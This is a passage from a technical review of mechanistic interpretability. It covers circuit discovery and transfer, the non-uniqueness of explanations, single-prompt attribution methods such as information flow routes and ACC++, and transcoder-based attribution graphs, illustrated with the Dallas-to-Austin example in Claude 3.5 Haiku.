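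Makou and colleagues also added band-specific edges to the edges common to all conditions. The added edges raised accuracy on other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. The paper describes them as edges found for one condition only, but it also reports that such edges contribute almost nothing, and the gains here equal the whole gap between the common edges and the full circuit. The test therefore probably added all the remaining edges of each circuit. It would still show that edges chosen on one band help on the others.

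The researchers also ran a test that did not depend on the circuits. They took the residual stream at the final position from a prompt in one band and inserted it into a run on a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output switched to the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band. However, the swap worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M. By then the model may already have found the answer, so the test shows that the model stores the answer in a common form across bands but reveals little about how it found it. The prediction does settle later for rare words than for common ones.

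A method that never detects a difference would also produce these results. Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, chosen by the first token of the prompt. One rule was to copy a word from the prompt, and the other was to look up the prompt's last word in a table memorised in training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, disabling attention heads in the last three layers harmed copying but not the memorised answers, and disabling the MLPs there did the reverse.

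On these six models, the same search found circuits that overlapped by 0.79 when they were for the same rule and by 0.21 when they were for different rules. Circuit size alone predicts an overlap of 0.14. The edges specific to one rule did not help on the other. The procedure can therefore detect a real difference, although this one, a split between attention heads and MLPs, is easy to find.

A second experiment, on subject–verb agreement, gave similar results. Circuits did better on their own band by at most 1.9 percentage points, and the advantage was statistically reliable in only one of the five models.

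Since only the vocabulary varied, the study does not refute the transfer failures between templates. It came closest to changing the structure when it removed the ten distractors, in Pythia-160M. The circuit found on these shorter prompts scored 80.4% on the standard prompts, close to the 82.7% it scored on the shorter ones, and Makou and colleagues count this as broad transfer. But the standard circuit scored 92.4% on the standard prompts, so the transferred circuit falls 12 percentage points short by the comparison that Rai and colleagues use. ACDC also kept or removed each edge at all positions together, so the study could miss bands that use the same edge at different positions.

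### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

A circuit's score also depends on which edges the test leaves intact. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges the search selected, while source-level evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. If a head has 50 outgoing edges and the search selected three, edge-level evaluation keeps those three and source-level evaluation keeps all 50.

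For the edges common to all five conditions, Makou and colleagues found that source-level accuracy was higher by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70M and by 85 in Pythia-1.4B (about 97% instead of about 12%). A researcher who used only the source-level test would conclude that these few edges explain almost everything. The test would also miss differences between two circuits that use the same components but connect them differently.

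Source-level scores can still show that a set of heads and MLPs is enough for a task, but they cannot show that the selected connections are enough.

### How many explanations fit one network

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available kind of data could, in principle, single out its value. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual criteria of mechanistic interpretability single out one explanation of a network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and tested every possible circuit.

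Each of 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly on its own. For each circuit, the researchers found an average of 536 ways to read its neurons as logic gates that fit the activations. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could carry out the steps. They found 159 matches that passed every interchange test, including some for each algorithm. Even a perfect interchange score therefore does not show which algorithm the network uses.

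The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. The number fell when a network had to learn several logic functions at once, at least up to four functions. Language models are far larger but also learn far more tasks, so these toy results do not predict how many explanations a language model's behaviour will have.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) provides some evidence from pretrained models. It tested every subset of selected groups of neurons and found that alternative sufficient groups were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

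*All Circuits Lead to Rome* searched GPT-2 for an IOI circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96. Each chose the right name every time, even with all other edges set to zero.

In GPT-2, removing either circuit cut accuracy to about 46%, near chance for two names, although almost all of the other circuit remained. In the small example, by contrast, removing unit A or B leaves the other working. The search favoured circuits whose removal breaks the task, which may explain the difference. The result shows that very different sets of edges can do the task, but not that the full model normally uses both as separate routes.

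*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) disputes the idea that such circuits are interchangeable. Mahale varied seven choices in the search for an IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, such as the metric and the replacement values, and obtained 7,561 results. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges, and their behaviour agreed barely more often than chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.015).

The conflict between Mahale's results and those of Makou and colleagues is smaller than it seems. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten edges, and about half qualified on comprehensiveness, which usually measures how much removing a circuit harms the model, not whether the circuit works alone. Makou and colleagues used a single search procedure, and in the four larger models each of their circuits kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy.

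### The dead-salmon argument

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using a standard analysis, they found brain regions that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. They had made so many comparisons, without correcting for the number, that some came out positive by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because several of its methods produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It proposes to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate and to test it against explicit alternatives. In the simplest test, researchers apply the same method to N randomised copies of the network and calculate

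p = (1 + k) / (N + 1)

where k is the number of copies whose explanations score at least as well as the real one. With 20 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The paper applied this test to probes, simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. Probes trained on every layer of BERT, a 2018 language model, predicted whether a film review was positive much better than guessing. But at no layer did they do significantly better than probes trained on the same layer of 100 randomised copies of BERT.

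Testing a method on randomised networks can show that it finds explanations where there is nothing to explain, but it can't show whether A or B is right in the small example. When a model seems to use different mechanisms on two sets of prompts, the natural alternative is that it uses one mechanism and the search results vary. Researchers can estimate how much they vary by repeating the search on new samples from the same set.

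*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* measured the overlap between circuits found on resampled datasets, which averaged 0.56. It tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. The copying circuits in Pythia-1.4B, with an overlap of 0.385, would fall far below this threshold. Yet circuits from different runs worked equally well on one another's data. A minimum overlap can therefore identify reproducible circuits, but it may reject circuits that describe the same mechanism.

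### Keeping only the stable edges

Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, proposes reporting only the edges that survive a range of reasonable settings. The method starts from an attribution graph, which shows for one prompt how a model's features affect one another and the output. Researchers normally prune this graph with two thresholds, one for nodes and one for edges. CIRCUS prunes it with several combinations and gives each edge a score:

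s(e) = number of settings that keep edge e / total number of settings

Edges with a score of 1 form the core. Parekh treats edges that score at least 0.5 but below 1 as possible alternative routes, and those below 0.5 as noise. If each setting were simply stricter than the last, the core would be the same as the strictest result, so Parekh combines loose node thresholds with strict edge thresholds, and vice versa.

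On short factual prompts in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the core was about 40 times smaller than the set of edges that at least one setting kept. In a patching test on 20 prompts, inserting the core's activations from a prompt with a different answer shifted the output towards that answer by 19.4 on average. Patching the same number of random nodes shifted it by 6.8, and patching every node that at least one setting kept shifted it by 34.2.

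The core is a cautious summary that can leave out part of the mechanism. If half the settings kept A and the other half kept B, the core would contain neither. The loss can be large. In the copying task, the edges common to all conditions recovered 14% of performance in the largest model, while those common to most conditions recovered nearly all of it. CIRCUS also varies only the pruning of a single graph, so it cannot reveal errors in the graph itself.

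### Tests for a different mechanism

A claim that a model uses different mechanisms on two sets of prompts should pass five tests:

1. **Repeated searches.** Circuits from different sets overlap less than circuits of similar size from repeated searches on the same set.
2. **Transfer in both directions.** Each circuit works on its own prompts but falls short on the other set, compared with the circuit found there. The tests are edge-level, and the failure remains after researchers combine the edges that most repeated searches select.
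3. **More than one score.** The result holds with different metrics and replacement values. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared circuits of equal size and found that a standard faithfulness score preferred the one that matched the model's answers less well in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the search method.
4. **Selective damage.** In the full model, disabling the components specific to one set harms performance on that set but not on the other, and vice versa. This is the most direct test of the third claim, and the six models with two rules passed it.
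5. **A known difference.** The same procedure detects separate mechanisms in a model where researchers have confirmed them by other means.

Among the template results, the indirect object identification (IOI) variants with names and letters are a strong candidate for different circuits carrying out the same computation. But the failure to transfer between them does not show that damaging one circuit would impair only one variant.

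## Tracing one prompt without a contrasting prompt

Most of the circuits described so far summarize many prompts, and most of the methods used to find them compare each prompt with a corrupted one. Single-prompt attribution instead traces which components produced an output in one ordinary run of the model. It needs no corrupted prompt, aligned positions or template, so it can in principle work on any text.

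### Dividing an output among the components that wrote it

Single-prompt attribution relies on the final residual-stream vector being a sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all components at that position. A token's logit is the dot product of this final vector with a direction that belongs to the token, apart from a rescaling step that researchers usually treat as fixed. The logit therefore splits into one share per component:

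logit(t) = (o₁ + o₂ + … + oₙ) · w_t = o₁ · w_t + o₂ · w_t + … + oₙ · w_t

where o₁ to oₙ are the component outputs and w_t is the direction for token t.

As an invented example, suppose the residual stream has only two numbers. The first is the logit of "Mary" and the second the logit of "John". Three components write to the final position:

| Component | Output | Share of "Mary" logit | Share of "John" logit | Share of logit difference |
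|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| C | (0, −1) | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Total | (4, 2) | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The division is exact, but the ranking depends on which output the researcher chooses to explain. B raises the logit of "Mary" but makes the model less likely to prefer "Mary" to "John", because it raises the logit of "John" more. C doesn't change the logit of "Mary", but it supplies half of the logit difference by lowering the logit of "John".

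The table covers only the last step of the computation. A might be a head that copied "Mary" because earlier heads directed its attention there, and those earlier heads might contribute nothing directly to either name. To find them, a method has to divide up A's inputs in the same way and repeat this back to the start of the model.

### Information flow routes

*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) introduced an early algorithm of this kind for language models. It treats a run of the model as a graph whose nodes are the residual-stream vectors at each position after every attention block and every MLP. The edges into a node are the terms that add up to it: the previous vector at that position and either the MLP's output or the attention heads' outputs. Each head's output is itself a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to, so it provides a separate term for each token.

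An edge's score depends on how close its term z is to the resulting sum y:

proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖ − ‖y − z‖, 0)

Here ‖ ‖ is the sum of a vector's absolute values. The edge's importance is its term's proximity divided by the total proximity of all the terms. In the example, y is (4, 2), so ‖y‖ is 6. The proximities are 6 − 2 = 4 for A, 6 − 3 = 3 for B and 0 for C, because 6 − 7 is negative. The importances are then 0.57 for A, 0.43 for B and 0 for C, even though C supplies half of the logit difference.

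The algorithm starts at the last layer's vector at the final position and keeps every incoming edge whose importance exceeds a threshold, such as 0.03. It then repeats this at the nodes those edges come from. One forward pass provides all the values it needs. Ferrando and Voita processed 50 IOI examples in 5 seconds, compared with a reported 8 minutes for ACDC.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, the routes consisted largely of heads that Wang and colleagues had identified, plus several others that were active on nearly every prompt. To isolate what was specific to IOI, Ferrando and Voita returned to a contrasting template and subtracted how often each head was active on sentences with three different names. This removed the extra heads, along with the previous token heads, which were active on both kinds of sentence.

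Ferrando and Voita also used the year-span task to argue that patching is fragile. The first study of this task contrasted normal prompts with prompts whose start year ends in 01. Ferrando and Voita found the same heads active on both, but the heads involved in comparing years became less important when the start year ended in 00. They are right that the choice of contrast matters, but a head that is active on two prompts may write "later than 41" on one and "later than 01" on the other. Patching can detect this difference, which a count of active heads would miss.

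The method is most useful on text for which nobody has a template. Ferrando and Voita used it to trace the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 1,000 sentences of web text. Almost all of the previous token heads they identified were among the most important heads in their layers. Heads that join the pieces of a word split by the tokenizer were also among the most important in the lower layers. The part of speech of function words, such as prepositions, could largely be identified from which components were important. The patterns for nouns, verbs and other content words were much more mixed.

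Almost all the patterns in one cluster came from the first full stop in a text. At that token, nearly all components between the first and last few layers contributed almost nothing, and it functioned for later tokens like the marker that opens a text. This happened even when the full stop did not end a sentence, as in "St. Thomas".

Ferrando and Voita then compared web text with code, arithmetic and other languages. Some of the most important heads for addition were among the least important on web text. Addition and subtraction mostly used the same heads, but a few heads were active for only one of the two operations.

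These results show where large contributions come from, not what the model would do without them. Mueller and colleagues therefore classify the method as non-causal. On their benchmark, its arithmetic circuits in Llama-3.1 were much closer to the full model than random circuits (a distance of 0.22 versus 0.75). But on IOI, its circuits were farther from the full model than random ones in both Llama-3.1 (0.83 versus 0.74) and Gemma-2 (0.75 versus 0.69). The benchmark tests the choice between two answers, so a circuit probably scores badly if many of its edges belong to components that do the same thing on both prompts.

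In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared how models form the past tense in English and Chinese. Chinese verbs do not change form with tense, so they had no wrong form to contrast with the right one and used information flow routes instead. In the half-billion-parameter Qwen2, a head that copies the verb was active in both languages, while a head that promotes past-tense forms was frequently active only in English.

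Zhang and colleagues also report that the method tends to find more generic components and larger circuits than path patching. In another model, BLOOM-560M, the correlation between how often each head was active on two tasks was 0.72 for English and Chinese IOI, and still 0.48 for English IOI and the unrelated English past-tense task. They suspect that many of the heads shared by English IOI and the past-tense task are important for text in general.

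### How ACC++ explains a head's attention

Information flow routes take each head's attention as given. They can show that a head moved information from "Mary" to the end of the sentence, but not why it attended to "Mary". *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) introduced a method called ACC to answer that question, and Franco and colleagues refined it into ACC++.

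Before a head assigns attention weights, it computes a score for each pair of tokens:

score(d, s) = x_dᵀ Ω x_s = Σₖ (x_d · uₖ) σₖ (vₖ · x_s)

Here x_d is the residual-stream vector at the token that attends, x_s is the vector at the token it attends to, and Ω combines the head's query and key weights. Singular value decomposition factors Ω into pairs of directions uₖ and vₖ, each pair with a strength σₖ. The score is high when one token's vector points along uₖ and the other's along the matching vₖ. Each head in GPT-2 small has 64 such pairs.

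ACC++ uses these directions to trace a circuit:

1. Pick a head and a pair of tokens on which it places a lot of attention, such as the final "to" attending to "Mary".
2. Write the residual stream at "to" as the sum of the outputs of all earlier components.
3. Project each output onto each direction uₖ. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
4. Use integrated gradients to rank the candidates by how much they raise the head's attention to "Mary".
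5. Remove candidates from the top of the ranking until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed signals are the explanation.
6. Repeat the process for the attention heads that wrote those signals, until none remain.

ACC++ also uses the directions vₖ to search for signals at the tokens the head could attend to. The trace begins with the components that contribute directly to an output the researcher chooses, such as the logit of "Mary".

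The threshold is k/d, where d is the number of tokens the head can attend to and k is between 1.5 and 2.5. Equal attention to every token would give each a weight of 1/d. In an invented example, suppose the head can attend to ten tokens, "Mary" has a score of 4 and the other nine have scores of 0. "Mary" then gets 0.86 of the attention. If three signals contribute 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5 to the score, removing the largest lowers the weight to 0.45, and removing the next lowers it to 0.15. With k = 2.5 the threshold is 0.25, so ACC++ stops after the second signal and leaves out the third.

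If either of two signals is enough to sustain a head's attention, ACC++ continues until it has removed both, so it handles this redundancy better than methods that change one component at a time.

### What ACC++ found

On IOI, ACC++ produced much smaller graphs than ACC. The table gives the average size for one prompt, along with the share of ACC++ signals that Franco and colleagues count as interpretable:

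| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ | Interpretable signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 | 50% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

A trace took 5 to 10 seconds on ordinary processors for the two smaller models and about a minute on a graphics processor for Gemma. 150 edges are still a lot to read, so the researchers used Claude to help reduce the graphs to readable figures.

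To interpret a signal, they collected 40 passages from the Pile in which it was strong and had a language model describe what the passages had in common. A second model then read 20 of those passages and 20 random ones, and judged whether the description fitted each. A signal counted as interpretable if the description fitted the strong passages significantly more often than the random ones. A description can pass this test and still miss much of what a signal does. The median accuracy of the judgements was 70% for signals in GPT-2 small, 65% in Pythia and 60% in Gemma, where guessing would give 50%.

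Franco and colleagues also traced 3,000 IOI prompts per model, covering 15 wordings and both orders of the two names, and grouped the circuits from correctly answered prompts by similarity. GPT-2 small's circuits split into two families according to the order of the names. Pythia's split into more families, which followed the wording. Gemma's did not divide cleanly by name order or wording. The families were clearest when the comparison included the directions that components used to communicate as well as which components were present. Researchers disagree about whether such families are different mechanisms.

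The traces suggest how GPT-2's two families differ. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. Another head writes a matching signal at the final "to", which leads a name mover to attend to "Kelly". When the right answer is the first name in the pair, the same name mover responds to looser cues about parallel structure. These labels come from a language model, so they are hypotheses. Researchers could test them by patching between sentences with the names in different orders.

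A multilingual experiment used 800 IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. Gemma and the multilingual model mGPT each used mostly the same heads and MLPs for all four languages, but some of the signals between these components were specific to a language. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language in mGPT, but only by language in Gemma.

Languages with more similar grammar had more similar circuits, with a correlation of 0.83 in mGPT and 0.80 in Gemma. Circuit similarity also correlated with how closely the languages are related, at 0.88 in mGPT and 0.84 in Gemma. However, four languages give only six pairs, and Franco and colleagues call the result suggestive.

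### Other methods that use one prompt

Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, split each activation into a relevant part and a remainder. They use fixed rules to carry both parts through later layers, then measure how much of a head's relevant part reaches another head or the output. The method takes seconds, while ACDC takes hours. It separated the heads in the hand-found circuits from other heads with an average score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect, across IOI, the year-span task and Python documentation completion.

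*Attention as a Routing Graph* (Manvi and Tajreen, 2026) describes a simpler method. The method scores each connection between tokens by multiplying the attention weight by the size of the information the head reads, then follows the strongest connections backwards from the final token. On 100 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, removing the selected connections lowered the logit difference by 5.30 on average, compared with 0.13 for the same number of random ones. Manvi and Tajreen acknowledge that part of this gap arises because the selected connections carry far more attention than the random ones.

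### The hidden baseline

Hsu and colleagues say their method needs no manually crafted examples, but on IOI they use a corrupted dataset of sentences with three random names. They define the relevant part of a head's output as its deviation from the head's average over those sentences, so a different dataset could change which heads look relevant.

ACC++ works without a second prompt but still uses a counterfactual. Franco and Crovella's *Why do attention heads attend where they do?* describes the aim of the original method as finding the smallest set of components such that "if those components hadn't written to that subspace, the attention wouldn't have happened". ACC++ evaluates this kind of counterfactual by setting a signal to zero. Its integrated gradients also start from attention scores of zero, at which the head attends equally to every token.

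Information flow routes also have a zero baseline, because ‖y − z‖ is the size of what remains after removing the term z. The shares in the three-component example have a zero baseline too, since a share of 3 means the logit would be 3 lower if A had written nothing and the other components had stayed the same.

The baseline affects which components look important. Suppose a component writes 5 along some direction on almost every prompt and 6 on the prompt under study. Its contribution is 6 when compared with zero, but only 1 when compared with its own average. A zero baseline therefore counts what a component does on every prompt as part of its contribution to this one, which probably helps explain why information flow routes find so many generic heads.

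The methods are still useful because a zero baseline is the same for every prompt and nobody has to write it, so researchers can apply it to ordinary text. The usual worry is that zero may put the model in an unnatural state. Franco and colleagues checked this by removing some of the signals while the model ran on IOI. The residual stream kept almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity close to 0.99, but the model's performance often changed much more than when they removed random signals. This is evidence that the signals affect the answer as well as the attention.

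A contrast can also come from tracing two possible outputs of the same prompt. Franco and colleagues gave Gemma the sentence "Mary gave me a book and a card", followed by its French translation without the last word. Gemma assigned "carte" (card) a probability of 0.99 and the next most likely word, "lettre" (letter), 0.004. The researchers traced each word's logit separately. Two heads that attend to the English word "card" appeared only in the trace for "carte", where they contributed 4.1 of the 21.9 logit units.

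The MLP in layer 24 made the largest contribution to "carte", 6.2 units, but it contributed 8.4 units to "lettre". Its net effect on the choice between the two words is therefore to favor "lettre" by 2.2 units. B has the same kind of effect in the three-component example. Comparing the traces reveals this without a second prompt, but the researcher still has to choose the alternative answer.

### Questions that one prompt cannot answer

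A trace of the logit difference can show which components favoured one answer over another, but not which property of the prompt made them do so. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", "Mary" is the first name, the name that occurs only once and the name farthest from the end. The model could be using any of these facts. To separate them, a researcher has to change the order of the names or repeat a different one and compare the results. Franco and colleagues also compared two prompts to show how much the English sentence mattered in the translation example. When they deleted it, the probability of "carte" fell from 0.99 to about 0.08.

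ACC++'s descriptions of signals can suggest which property matters, but they too depend on comparisons with other text. A single trace also can't show whether a component is specific to a task, because a head that helps with almost any sentence may contribute as much as one that only handles names. It can't show what would replace a component that stopped working, either. In GPT-2 small, the backup name movers took over only after Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers.

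Another gap in ACC++ is that it traces attention heads but not what causes an MLP to write a signal. When Gemma completes "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the trace shows the MLP in layer 17 writing a signal at "is". This signal leads a head in the next layer to attend to "Dallas" and move "Austin" to the end of the prompt. The trace doesn't explain why the MLP wrote that signal. Attribution graphs built from transcoders address that kind of question.

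## Transcoders and attribution graphs

MLPs are hard to trace through for two reasons. Their neurons are nonlinear, so researchers cannot divide an MLP's output among its inputs as simply as they divide a logit among components. A single neuron may respond to several unrelated things, so a list of active neurons may explain little. Researchers try to solve both problems with a transcoder, a network they train to imitate an MLP and then analyse in its place.

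### How a transcoder differs from a sparse autoencoder

Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, write the transcoder for one layer as

z(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec

Here x is the vector that enters the MLP, and z(x) lists the activations of the transcoder's features. ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of W_enc) that determines when it is active, and a decoder vector (a column of W_dec) that it then adds to the output. Training brings TC(x) close to the MLP's output while allowing only a few features to be active at once. Yang and colleagues kept the 48 largest activations and set the rest to zero.

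A sparse autoencoder can have the same form as a transcoder, but it reconstructs the vector it reads. An autoencoder trained on an MLP's output might show that the output contains a "Texas" feature, but not what in the input led the MLP to produce it. A transcoder reads the MLP's input and predicts its output, so each of its features links the two.

Transcoders make paths through the MLP linear because an active feature passes on its value unchanged. Suppose a "Dallas" feature in an early layer has an activation of 2 and a decoder vector of (1, 0.5), and a "Texas" feature in a later layer has an encoder vector of (2, −1). The dot product is 1.5, so "Dallas" contributes 2 × 1.5 = 3 to the input of "Texas". If "Dallas" were twice as active, it would contribute twice as much. The only nonlinearity left is the threshold that the total input to "Texas" must exceed to activate it.

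### Building the graph

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published two papers on a method based on transcoders. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the method, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, apply it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The result is an attribution graph of the features active on one prompt. The researcher builds it as follows:

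1. Run the model on the prompt and store its attention weights, the scaling factors of its normalisation steps and the output of every MLP.
2. Replace the MLPs with transcoders.
3. Freeze the attention weights and scaling factors at their stored values, so that they no longer depend on the features.
4. At each layer and position, add an error term equal to the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's.
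5. Calculate an edge from each active feature to every later one and to the output.
6. Prune the nodes and edges that have little influence on the output.
7. Group features that play similar roles into supernodes and label them.

In the version with one transcoder per layer, the edge from feature s to feature t is

A(s → t) = a_s · (d_sᵀ J e_t)

where a_s is the activation of s, d_s is its decoder vector and e_t is the encoder vector of t. J is the frozen Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a change in the residual stream at one layer and position reaches another through the residual connections and the frozen attention heads. If the two features are at the same position and no attention head contributes, the part in brackets is just the dot product in the "Dallas" example.

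Apart from any constant bias, the edges into a feature add up to its input. With invented numbers, the edges into "Texas" might be:

| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| "State" | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| "Dallas as a first name" | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Error terms | | | 0.4 |
| Total | | | 4.0 |

These edges measure each activation against zero, as the traces in the previous section do. Zero is a more natural baseline for transcoder features than for attention heads, because most features are inactive on most prompts.

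To decide what to prune, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge, rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1, and add up the influence along all paths. If 10% of the output's input comes directly from node X and 50% from node Y, which gets 60% of its own input from X, then X's influence is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and leaves a graph that explains 20% less of the behaviour.

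Ameisen and colleagues mostly use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. This shortens the average path in the graphs from 3.7 steps to 2.3. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a seven-step chain of only Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer. But the model may actually amplify "Copenhagen" layer by layer, in which case the shorter graph misrepresents how it works.

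The error terms guarantee that the replacement produces exactly the same output as the original model on the prompt, so this match is not evidence that the graph is right. A harder test runs the transcoders without error terms or frozen attention. On prompts that an 18-layer model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, the largest cross-layer transcoder then gave the same most likely next token as the original 50% of the time.

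### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that the model gets from "Dallas" to "Austin" both through "Texas" and directly. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, while features for the word "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" together activate "say Austin", which raises the logit of "Austin". There are also direct edges from "Dallas" to "say Austin".

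The researchers checked the graph by setting each group of features in the original model to a negative multiple of its normal value. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but not "Texas". When the researchers suppressed "say a capital", the model gave answers that were not capitals.

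They then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because the model gave the capital of a state that the prompt never mentioned or implied. A single prompt was enough to suggest the mechanism, but this test, the most convincing one, required a minimal pair.

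These interventions are coarse because they change whole groups of features at once. The researchers also usually tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect. The procedure fixes the values of features before the chosen layer, so some agreement with the graph is automatic. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the method more systematically in the 18-layer model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the model. Predictions were reasonably accurate one layer after a change, but errors grew in later layers, especially in the predicted size of the effect. The graphs are therefore more useful for identifying which features matter than for predicting exactly what an intervention will do.

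### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even in these the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

One cause of failure is frozen attention. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the model answers "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It doesn't show that an attention head attended to the earlier "Sally" because it also came after "Aunt". When Claude 3.5 Haiku chose option B in a question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer to the letter B in the list but didn't show why the model chose 1945. Patching and ACC++ can both be used to investigate why a head attends to a token, so attribution graphs are less useful than either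 method on prompts like these.

Error terms are another problem, because a graph cannot show what produces them. In the graph for a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the model's refusal features. Transcoders are likely to do worst on unusual inputs like this, because they are trained on more ordinary text.

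Inactive features can matter too, but a graph normally leaves them out. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, a researcher has to know that these features would otherwise have been active. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing Michael Jordan with an invented person, Michael Batkin, and expect such pairs to be key to many future analyses.

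Finally, each graph describes one prompt, and graphs for different prompts can be hard to compare. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, because the transcoder had divided the concept among more specific features. Two graphs with no shared features may therefore describe the same mechanism, just as two circuits with few shared edges may.

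These gaps limit what a researcher can conclude from finding nothing suspicious in a graph. Lindsey and colleagues consider such a result only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

### Replications and work on attention

*Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source version of the method, which people can also use through Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features of language models.

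The interpretability company Goodfire tested the method on the year-span task, for which earlier researchers had identified individual neurons in GPT-2 small. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* builds one graph, for the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and then interprets the main features by running about 100 versions of the sentence with different start years.

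The known neurons favour years after the start year and suppress earlier ones. The transcoder features also favoured later years in the original prompt, but some behaved differently on other versions of it. The most influential feature for one answer promoted large numbers whatever the start year, so it could favour 62 even after 90. Another was active only for start years from 6 to 14. One prompt was enough to find features relevant to 1711, but testing them across the template was necessary to show that some did not compare years in general.

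Yang and colleagues extended the method to Gemma-3-4B, a model that reads images as well as text. They intervened on the version with transcoders in place of MLPs. These experiments can show that the graph describes this replacement model, but they are weaker evidence about the original model than the Dallas experiments.

Several groups are working on the attention problem. Ameisen and colleagues suggest dividing each attention score among pairs of features, one from each of the two tokens. In the "Aunt Sally" example, a useful pair might be "this token is Aunt" and "the token before this one was Aunt". This is difficult because 100 active features at each token give 10,000 possible pairs. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced circuit tracing with attention. Neuronpedia also features work on interpretable attention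 by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University.

### Reading many graphs

Labelling and grouping the features in one graph can take a researcher one to two hours. A graph for a short factual prompt in Gemma-2-2B has 600 to 5,000 features, so studying many prompts requires some automation.

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026; first published in 2025) groups features by how they respond to related prompts. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five probe prompts with a similar structure but different content. Fixed rules then assign each feature a role. For example, one feature in the Dallas graph was active at the word "is". In the probes it was also active at "the" and "as", but always just before the word "capital", so the method labelled it "say capital".

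To test the groups, Birardi and Paulo used them to change the model's answer from one state capital to another, as Lindsey and colleagues had done with Sacramento. This worked for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states. Because researchers had already labelled the Dallas graph by hand, the automatic groups could be compared directly with human ones. The automatic groups made the model answer "Austin" to questions about 40 of the other 49 states, while the human groups did so for 38 and random features for none.

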